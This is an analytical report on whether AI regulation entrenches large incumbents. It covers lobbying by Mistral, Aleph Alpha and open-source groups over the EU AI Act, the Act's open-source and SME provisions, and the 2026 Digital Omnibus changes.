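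Some of this should carry over to AI. A hospital choosing a high-risk system may prefer a supplier with a large legal department, as websites preferred Google, and a fixed cost can stop some products from ever being made. But the GDPR reached almost every firm with a website, and it both added work and reduced income. A law on frontier models does neither to a startup. The costs of entry also differ. A few thousand euros in legal advice can make a cheap app unviable, whereas training a frontier model already costs so much that few firms can try. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that this expense, together with the low cost of serving each extra customer, pushes the most advanced part of the market towards monopoly even without regulation. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, and a badly drafted rule could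 do the most damage there.

### Lighter rules for small firms

The usual remedy is what economists call regulatory tiering, which sets lighter duties, or none, for firms below a certain size. William Brock and David Evans explained the theory in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). When a rule covers one more firm, that firm must pay a fixed cost to comply, and the regulator must pay to inspect it. If the firm is small and causes little harm, those costs can exceed the harm the rule prevents, and society is better off exempting it. The argument depends on harm growing with firm size, as it roughly does with factory smoke. It would not hold for a ten-person firm that released a dangerous AI model.

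Tiering also leads some firms to stay small to keep the exemption. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen measured this effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Between 1995 and 2007, French firms clustered just below 50 employees, and unusually few had just over 50. The economists estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced welfare by 3.4% of GDP, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

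Those losses were so large because thousands of French firms have about 50 employees and the duties above the line were expensive. Perhaps a few dozen companies are near a line at 10^26 operations, and few would give up a better model to save $283,000. Some might train just below the line or improve the model afterwards through fine-tuning, but New York and California both count the computation used in fine-tuning towards the total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

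### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can burden small firms most by accident, but the more serious charge is that large firms want it to. Marc Andreessen took the terms "bootleggers" and "Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used them in 1983 to explain bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. The bans closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers, in Yandle's account, could quietly reward those politicians.

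The alliance affects both whether a rule passes and what kind of rule it is. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power stations to fit scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the East, where the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop customers from switching to cleaner coal from the West. A simple limit on emissions would have served the environmental groups but not the mining interests.

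Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the same in AI. Large technology firms are organised and have much to gain from the details of the rules, while each member of the public has little at stake, so he would rely on long-standing general law, such as liability for harm. Yet the best evidence that rules entrench incumbents comes from the GDPR, which regulates personal data in general rather than a single technology.

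### What the large AI developers supported and opposed

If the large developers are bootleggers, they should support rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. In 2023 some seemed to. Besides Altman's call for licences, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing for the most capable models. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring government approval to train and release the largest models, names Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the public supporters of approval regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

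The record on legislation is more mixed. It includes the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

| Developer | Supported or accepted | Opposed or tried to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for powerful models (2023); EU code (2025) | Draft AI Act (2022); SB 1047 (2024); separate state AI laws (2025) |
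| Anthropic | SB 1047 after amendments (2024); SB 53 and EU code (2025) | Earlier version of SB 1047 (2024) |
| Google | EU code, with reservations (2025) | A new licensing agency (2023); SB 1047 (2024); separate state AI laws (2025) |
| Meta | Voluntary White House commitments (2023) | SB 1047 (2024); EU code and separate state AI laws (2025) |
| xAI | SB 1047, through Elon Musk (2024); safety chapter of EU code (2025) | The rest of the EU code (2025) |

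OpenAI's record fits Yandle's story poorly. While Altman was touring capitals in 2023, Time magazine reported that his company had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have directly bound hardly any startups. A company seeking protection from competitors had little reason to oppose it. Like most regulated businesses, OpenAI accepted regulation in principle but resisted specific bills.

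Anthropic fits the bootlegger role better, since it has backed laws that its competitors fought. It already published a safety policy and test results for its models, so SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such policies, costs it less than it costs a company that does not. But the competitors that SB 53 covers are Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so any advantage Anthropic gains is over other large companies. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark also criticised the draft RAISE Act as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's author, rejected that criticism, but it does not fit well with the claim that Anthropic wants regulation to drive small firms out of the market.

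The July 2026 fight over Chinese models gives the critics a stronger case, because a restriction would have hurt startups directly. Even the narrower controls that Amodei favoured could have brought customers to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Which rules burden small firms

A duty on everyone who uses AI to make decisions about people is hardest on small firms, because it reaches companies with no connection to AI development. California's AB 1018 proposed such a duty, with definitions so wide that the state's water board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* puts the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The estimate again comes from language models and may be several times too high. But even a quarter of the lower figure is $50,000 a year, which would matter far more to a shop with a dozen employees than to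 a bank.

Rules that require every provider in a broad class to document its product, keep records or run a quality management system are hardest on a new firm making its first product. They are bearable for a firm that is already regulated, such as a maker of medical devices. The startups' complaint about these rules is well founded, and tiered requirements or free templates would help.

Rules that apply only to companies carrying out very large training runs can hardly burden small firms directly, since any company that can afford such a run can also afford the paperwork. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power. Developers can still pass costs on to small customers through higher prices, but a cost of €1.4 million spread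 over all the buyers of a frontier model is very little for each.

A frontier rule affects small firms if its duties extend to models built on the ones it covers. Rinehart read the draft RAISE Act this way, which could have included a startup's adapted version of a covered model. A fixed compute threshold will also cover smaller developers as the cost of 10^26 operations falls below €2 billion. Adding a revenue threshold guards against that, but it exempts a small company that somehow trains a very powerful model.

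## How did Mistral and open-source groups change the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated finished AI systems according to what people used them for. A developer who only published a model had no duties. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission.

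By March 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, wanted to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, another member, objected that this would cover many activities that weren't risky at all. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counts 67 meetings on AI that members reported that month. Parliament then settled on a milder, separate list of duties for "foundation models".

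The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b set duties for every developer of a foundation model, including those who gave the model away under an open-source licence. Another amendment exempted open-source components from most of the Act, but not foundation models. Article 28b had no threshold for revenue or computing power, so a volunteer group had the same duties as Google.

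### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

In an open letter, 150 European companies soon made the startups' case, warning of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". Few would have called the letter's three initiators underdogs. They were René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture investor; and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral and held shares in it.

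As a minister in 2022, Cédric O said that Europe needed more regulation of AI. A year later, he wrote that Parliament's text in effect prohibited European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that France's public ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues.

Mistral was a few months old, had about twenty employees and had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department and dined with President Macron. Stanislas Polu, whose startup Dust was also represented at the dinner, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, it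 asked the government to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves.

This underdog framing also appealed to national interests. The powerful incumbents were American, and the small challengers stood for a European industry that could do without them. That made the argument attractive to governments with an industrial policy. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. His ministry was already at least somewhat receptive to the startups. It had decided that it wanted to be more visible in AI, as an internal memo recommended in April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's recorded meetings.

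### The December compromise

The European Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of an EU law in closed meetings called trilogues. By October 2023, the negotiators were considering tiered rules, with the heaviest duties for "very capable" models. In a paper for governments, Google (2023) objected that computing power and user numbers were "unsuitable to determine risk". It preferred tests of what a model does, which it compared to crash tests for cars. Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models.

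The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) records that the meeting of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no fines at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

The three governments did not get this. By the final trilogue, on 6 to 8 December, the Council's negotiating mandate accepted a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Parliament had wanted a threshold below 10^25. They agreed on 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model has systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so under the Council's figure no model would have been in the systemic-risk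 tier at the time. The agreed threshold covered GPT-4 but none of the models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made.

| Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts | Moved: only for models with systemic risk, and with no general duty to use outside experts |
| Test for performance, safety and cybersecurity | Moved: only for models with systemic risk |
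| Check the suitability and bias of training data | Reduced to a description in the technical documentation |
| Cut and log energy use | Reduced to a known or estimated figure in the documentation |
| Technical documentation and instructions for firms that build on the model | Kept, but not for most open models |
| Quality management system | Dropped |
| Registration in an EU database | Dropped; developers notify the Commission of models above the line |
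| Safeguards against unlawful output from generative models | Dropped as a separate duty |
| Summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | Widened: a summary of all training content, for every general-purpose model |

The self-regulation proposal became the voluntary code of practice, which companies help to write. But the Commission judges whether the code is good enough, can impose its own rules if it isn't, and can fine developers who break the Act.

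Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde that the Act was now "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, who ran Aleph Alpha, called it fine and credited a lot of work "on the finish line". The startups had wanted no rules for models at all, so this was only a partial win. In 2024 Mensch was still arguing that the training-data summary should not force him to reveal business secrets.

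### The charge that Mistral fought for Microsoft

In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and offer its models on Microsoft's servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied as Europe's alternative to American giants. People involved in the Act had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the startups and large companies together captured the process.

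Mensch had argued in a November 2023 post on X that the Act began as a product safety law and should have stayed one, with strict duties for a medical tool and few for a game. He said a model had no use of its own, so regulating it made as little sense as regulating a programming language because people can write viruses in it. He also attacked the tiers that were supposed to help companies like his, arguing that a threshold would divide the market into incumbents with enough lawyers to grow past it and newcomers without them.

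A partnership like Microsoft's with Mistral usually takes more than a few weeks to arrange, so the talks probably overlapped with the end of the negotiation. That would be awkward for a company that presented itself as the route to independence from American technology. The overlap wouldn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying, and Corporate Europe Observatory cites no document that does. Mistral sold models, so it had its own reasons to oppose rules on them.

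The result does not look much like a Microsoft victory either, because the only model in the upper tier belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft's closest partner. The large companies had also done plenty of their own lobbying. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles. In March 2023, before Mistral was founded, Microsoft told the Commission to regulate applications rather than technology, the same argument Mistral later made.

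A weaker version of the charge, that the large companies benefited whether or not anyone planned it, is easier to defend. They wanted fewer duties on models, and a French startup could ask for that at the Élysée with a more appealing story than theirs. Every Google or Meta model trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs also avoided the quality management and risk assessment requirements.

### Five requests from the open-source groups

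The open-source campaign was separate and much more modest. EleutherAI and its five partners had no ministers to argue for them, but in their joint paper of July 2023 they asked for changes to Parliament's text and proposed wording.

1. *Define "AI component".* The Act has no formal definition. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes the term.
2. *Protect collaborative development and public repositories.* They got most of this. The same recital explains that publishing a component on an open repository does not in itself make it a commercial product. The Act also spares people who publish open tools and components from duties to the firms that use them, but this does not cover general-purpose models.
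3. *Give open-source developers a voice in the AI Office.* The Commission did set up the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. An advisory forum has places for startups, small firms, academics and civil society, though none specifically for open source. Parliament had proposed the office before the paper came out.
4. *Let researchers test in real conditions.* The groups wanted to put demonstrations online without triggering the Act. The research exemption still excludes real-world testing, and the separate rules on testing high-risk systems require official approval.
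5. *Scale the duties on foundation models.* The Act has two tiers, but commercial use, which the groups had suggested as one trigger for the heavier duties, doesn't move a model into the upper one.

On the fifth request, the final Act required less of open projects than the groups had offered. The groups had accepted risk assessment and documentation, but for models below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act requires no risk assessment from any developer and exempts open models from most of the documentation.

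So the groups' paper cannot fully explain the exemption, and others were asking for more. Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, proposed that developers who published a model, its risk analysis and a guide to responsible use should have no further obligations, while closed models would need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. Stability AI, a British startup that released image models, argued in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that open models let organisations build their own AI without relying on "a handful of firms". Mistral also published its first models openly, and France had the company in mind during the negotiations.

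### How the open-source exemption works

The open-source exemption has separate rules for systems and models. AI systems are finished software, such as chatbots or CV screeners, and the Act generally does not apply to them if they are released under a free and open-source licence. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception surprisingly limited, because it ends if someone puts the system on the market for a prohibited or high-risk use. It also ends for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines. A free program that ranks job applicants is therefore still covered by the Act, though one that tidies up photographs may not be.

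Models come under Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, has four main duties for developers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining;
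- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must license the model so that anyone can access, use, modify and distribute it, and they must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Those based outside the EU also don't need a legal representative there, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists among the ordinary duties. They must all still have a copyright policy, provide a training summary and cooperate with the authorities.

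The reasoning is that some of the paperwork is redundant because anyone can examine a published model. But the weights do not show what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright, so those two duties remain.

Open-source models lose all of this relief if they have systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds to excuse such a model. Publishing a model's weights can substitute for documentation, but not for testing the model or reducing its dangers. The developer of a model with systemic risk has all four duties and must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents.

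### A small open model and a very large one

EleutherAI, the group that led the complaints about Article 28b, would have no duties under Article 53 for its Pythia research models. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or fragment of text. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10^22 operations.

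More than 1,200 researchers worked on BLOOM, a larger multilingual model that took about 4 × 10^23 operations to train on a French public supercomputer. If they released it for general use today under a licence that counted as open, they would need a copyright policy and a training summary. They have already published a search engine for the training data, so the summary would take them little work.

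Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download it, but that amount of computation alone is enough to remove the open-source exemption, so Meta must meet the full set of duties. The negotiators gave older models extra time, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

The threshold misses some strong models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled the leading American models of 2024, with about 3 × 10^24 operations by the same estimate. The Commission can still classify such a model as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of business users, but it must decide case by case.

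### The dispute over what counts as open

Developers have a reason to claim an open licence now that it has legal value. The consultancy inno3 warns of "open washing", in which a company calls a model open but restricts its use, and gives Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples. Llama fits, since Meta requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Mistral 7B-Instruct does not, because Mistral released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral Large 2, which was offered for research but not commercial use, would have been a better example.

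The 2025 guidelines partly settle this. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that cap the number of users, don't qualify. Narrow safety restrictions can be acceptable, which could help BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain harmful uses. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

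Some open-source advocates think a model isn't open unless the developer releases all its training data, because otherwise nobody can reproduce it. Others reply that almost no model would then qualify, because copyright and privacy law restrict the release of data. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition takes a middle position and requires detailed information about the data. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, describes the question as unsettled in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). She recommends the Initiative's definition as the minimum for public funding and wants an EU body to hold companies that claim the AI Act's open-source exemption to published criteria.

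The Act requires only the public summary of training data, so EleutherAI, which published its entire 800-gigabyte training set, gets the same relief as a company that publishes its weights but not its data. The joint paper had argued that meaningful transparency includes the data's origin, composition and processing, but the final rule was better for companies that publish only weights than for the volunteers.

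### The 2025 Code of Practice

The dispute resumed when independent experts, working with the AI Office, drafted the code of practice. The first draft required developers to adopt an acceptable use policy and to prohibit certain uses of their models. The standard definition of open-source software forbids restrictions on fields of use, so a developer that followed the draft could not have stayed open source.

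The Open Source Initiative had joined the drafting process and objected, as it recounts in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. It also pointed out that anyone who downloads a model can ignore the policy or strip out the restriction. The second draft kept the requirement. The Initiative and allied groups then wrote to the experts chairing the drafting, and the third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open-source models from having to ban certain uses. In the final code of July 2025, developers of open models need only warn users in the documentation against infringing copyright.

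This is the clearest case in the EU of an open-source group changing a text. The objection was specific, and although the drafters ignored it once, they later made a change that matched it. This account comes from the Initiative, which was also asking for donations, but the drafts are public. However, the argument that worked was about incompatible rules, and it didn't require anyone to believe that open-source developers were small or that large companies wanted to crush them.

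### Mistral under the Act in 2026

In 2024 Aleph Alpha moved away from competing with the largest language models and towards software that helps companies and governments use AI, which suggests that the cost of training was a bigger obstacle than Article 28b.

Mistral remained subject to the rules. In July 2025 it signed the code of practice and joined Airbus and other large European companies in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The 2026 amendments eased other parts of the Act but did not change the duties for general-purpose models in Article 53.

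Mistral's duties now depend on the model. It has all four basic duties for models it sells only as a service, such as Mistral Medium 3. For smaller models under the Apache licence, it has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mistral is also much closer to the systemic-risk threshold than it was. It trained Mistral Large 3, released under the Apache licence in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A cluster of that size can reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about four months. If a Mistral model crossed it, the open licence would no longer reduce the company's duties, and Mistral would have to argue that the model poses no systemic risk or take on the same duties as OpenAI. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the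 threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, and Mistral would gain from a higher one.

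## What relief does the EU AI Act give small firms, and who asked for it?

The compute threshold that Mistral fought over matters only to companies that train large models. Most AI startups build products on other people's models, and the AI Act affects them mainly through its rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The relief in those rules depends on company size.

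### Relief for SMEs in the 2024 Act

The Commission's first draft of April 2021 already offered small developers priority in official testing schemes and lower certification fees, two years before Mistral existed. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gave SMEs, a class that includes most startups, these concessions:

- They may describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design.
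- They get priority access to national regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Authorities may not fine a company for breaking the Act in a sandbox if it follows the agreed plan in good faith.
- They pay lower fees for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
- Those with fewer than ten staff may simplify parts of their quality management system.
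- They face lower maximum fines.

*Article 62* of the AI Act also requires national governments to train SMEs, answer their questions and help them take part in writing technical standards, a process large companies can more easily afford to join.

None of this relief changes the requirements for the system itself. A five-person company that sells CV-screening software must, like a multinational, manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, let a human overrule it and make it accurate and secure. Releasing the software under a free licence would not exempt it, because the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems like this one. Every provider may scale its quality management to its size, but that management must still be rigorous enough to ensure the system complies.

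The concessions cut paperwork, fees and waiting time, but did little to reduce the largest single cost, the quality management system, which only the smallest companies could simplify.

### The cap on fines

The Act caps an SME's fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is lower, while a large company's cap is whichever is higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists the figures as €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information.

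If a company with €20 million in turnover sells a system that the Act bans, such as one that infers employees' emotions at work, the SME rule caps its fine at 7 per cent of turnover, or €1.4 million, because that is less than the fixed sum of €35 million. Without the rule the cap would be €35 million, nearly two years of sales. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for any smaller company the fixed sum is the higher cap.

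These are maximum fines, and authorities must already consider a company's size and economic viability when setting the amount. The rule probably matters most to founders and investors working out the worst case.

On a literal reading, the rule would also prevent an authority from fining a startup that has raised money but not yet sold anything, because seven per cent of zero turnover is zero. The authority could still order the product off the market. Large cash reserves would not disqualify the startup, because a company with fewer than 250 staff needs to be under the limit for either turnover or total assets, not both.

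Developers of general-purpose models don't get this protection, because Article 101 of the Act applies the higher of its two limits on fines to companies of every size. A model developer with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, while a company of the same size that broke the high-risk rules could be fined at most €600,000.

### Small mid-caps and the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It extends some of the SME relief to small mid-caps. According to the preamble, these companies grow fast but struggle with administrative burdens much as SMEs do, and they shouldn't suddenly face the rules for large enterprises when they outgrow SME status. Such thresholds can hold companies back, as shown by French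 firms that stopped growing just short of 50 employees, but the Omnibus moves the threshold to a larger company size rather than removing it.

Small mid-caps may now use the simplified documentation form. The article on quality management now names them too, which adds little because it already required every provider to scale its quality management system to its size. Small mid-caps also get lower fine caps, but not for every breach.

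The Commission had proposed extending the penalty rules for SMEs to small mid-caps, according to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For a company with €150 million in turnover, that would have cut the maximum fine for a prohibited practice from €35 million to €10.5 million. But the final text gives small mid-caps the lower cap only for the other two levels of fines. Parliament's committees had asked for "minor modifications on fines", according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament briefing.

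| Maximum fine for | SME, €20 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €150 million, before the Omnibus | The same small mid-cap now | Large company, €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice | €1.4 million | €35 million | €35 million | €70 million |
| Most other breaches | €0.6 million | €15 million | €4.5 million | €30 million |
| False or incomplete information | €0.2 million | €7.5 million | €1.5 million | €10 million |

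Only SMEs still get priority in the national sandboxes and lower assessment fees. The Omnibus gives small mid-caps priority in a new EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office may set up. That sandbox would take only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have to apply to a national sandbox, and the Omnibus gives governments until August 2027 to open those.

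The change that could help startups most has had less attention. All SMEs, not just those with fewer than ten staff, may now simplify parts of their quality management system, though the Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts. Companies with "partner" or "linked" enterprises do not qualify. Under EU rules, another company usually counts as a partner once it holds a quarter of the shares, but there is an exception for venture capital funds. A startup with ordinary venture backing may therefore qualify, while one that sold a large stake to an industrial group does not.

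### Which companies count as small mid-caps

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. According to *EU policy note omnibus IV*, from Luxembourg's Chamber of Commerce, a small mid-cap is larger than an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

In June 2026, negotiators agreed to raise those limits elsewhere in EU law to 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. Paulic's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* lists the laws affected, which include the GDPR's record-keeping rules and the regulation on batteries but not the AI Act. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to the Commission's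 2025 recommendation, which has the lower limits. Unless the Commission revises that recommendation, a company with 900 staff could therefore count as a small mid-cap when it keeps data protection records but as a large company when it sells a high-risk AI system.

AI startups did not invent the small mid-cap category. European Family Businesses, a trade body for family-owned companies, says it was the first to call for it at EU level. According to its paper *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)*, the Commission adopted the idea in 2023 as part of a general package for growing companies. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi also asked for special consideration for medium-sized firms.

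ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) describes the extension of SME relief to small mid-caps as something the group "pushed for directly". ACT represents small app developers and has drawn much of its funding from Apple. Its lobbying may have helped, but the Commission was already making the same change in other laws and would probably have proposed it for AI anyway.

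In May 2025 SMEunited, which represents crafts and small enterprises, warned that the new enterprise category must not harm SMEs, especially micro firms (La Rocca, 2025, *EU revises enterprise categories, SMEunited fears repercussions for SMEs*). It worried, among other things, that larger companies would compete for funding meant for small ones. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the extension in the AI Act, arguing that it weakened consumer protection.

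According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that extending the special regime would save small mid-caps only €2.5 million a year, out of up to €429.5 million in savings from all its proposed changes to the Act.

### The delay for companies of every size

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for companies of every size. Duties on stand-alone systems for uses such as recruitment, education or credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties on AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts start a year later than planned, on 2 August 2028. The Commission estimated that its version of the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, at least 27 times as much as the relief for small mid-caps.

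The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Lawmakers thought starting on time would raise costs unnecessarily. This reasoning was unrelated to small companies.

A longer delay may even help incumbents. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, as long as their design does not change significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. An established vendor could therefore keep selling its 2026 recruitment tool in 2028 without meeting the new requirements, while a startup launching a rival that year would have to meet them all. Vendors update AI software often, so many would lose the exemption fairly soon. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2030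 if they are intended for public authorities.

Besides granting relief, the Omnibus banned AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems for producing child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

### The pause letters of 2025

Startups had asked for more than a delay to the high-risk rules. In the summer of 2025 dozens of them, including the video company Synthesia, the coding company Lovable and the scooter company Voi, asked the EU in an open letter to pause enforcement of the Act. Days later more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year "clock stop" on both the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to apply that August, and the high-risk duties, due a year later.

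The second letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 companies that the American venture firm General Catalyst brought together. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) lists founders of Mistral, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the software companies Mirakl and Personio among the signatories, alongside Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and Lufthansa. The letter warned that complex rules endangered "European champions" and every industry's ability to use AI. Because it defended Europe against foreign competitors, carmakers and airlines could sign it as easily as startups could.

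Hugo Weber, Mirakl's vice-president for corporate affairs, told Sifted that his company was comfortable with 90% of the Act. He wanted a clear line between a provider and a deployer, because a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's system takes on the provider's heavier duties, and nobody could tell him what counted as one. He also complained that regulators in 27 countries interpreted the law differently, which costs more for companies without the "deep pockets" of Big Tech.

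That last complaint is underdog framing, but Weber also feared that OpenAI and other American developers might withdraw from Europe if the EU regulated them too heavily. Mirakl needed the incumbents' models, so their interests matched on this point.

### Requests and results

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Startups and business leaders, mid-2025 | A pause in the Act, for two years in the second letter | Delayed high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months; left the duties on general-purpose models alone |
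| ACT | Relief for small mid-caps, practical tools, lighter duties on general-purpose models | Granted most of the first, little of the second and none of the third |
| SMEunited | No high-risk duties until standards and guidance were ready | Set fixed dates |
| CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028; 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content | Set those dates; gave four months' grace |
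| Consumer and digital rights groups | No delay, no reopening of the Act, and full registration of systems that developers judge not to be high-risk | Delayed the duties; kept a simpler registration |

The timing is closer to what the large technology companies requested than to what the small ones did. The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than the two dates CCIA Europe named. The Council and Parliament removed the condition and kept the dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That gave companies the longest delay the proposal had allowed, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, which is what SMEunited feared.

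The dates came from the Commission itself, and fixed dates are easier for everyone to plan around, so the match does not show that CCIA Europe won the argument. Telecoms companies, which are not small either, wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place, but they did not get this.

The German AI Association, which had publicised the €300,000 estimate of yearly compliance costs, got less than it first appeared to. In its response to the proposal (KIBV, 2026), it welcomed four changes as answers to its own demands, but lawmakers then altered three of them. They kept registration in a simpler form, kept a softened duty on companies to improve their staff's understanding of AI, and replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. Only the wider sandboxes survived roughly as the association had wanted.

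The groups that opposed the package won some of these changes. Trade unions and civil society organisations had first asked the Commission not to reopen the Act, and Corporate Europe Observatory called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". They could not stop the delay, but the EU's data protection authorities also opposed scrapping registration, and the Council and Parliament both restored a version of it. The two institutions also tightened a rule on using sensitive personal data to look for bias, so companies may do so only when strictly necessary.

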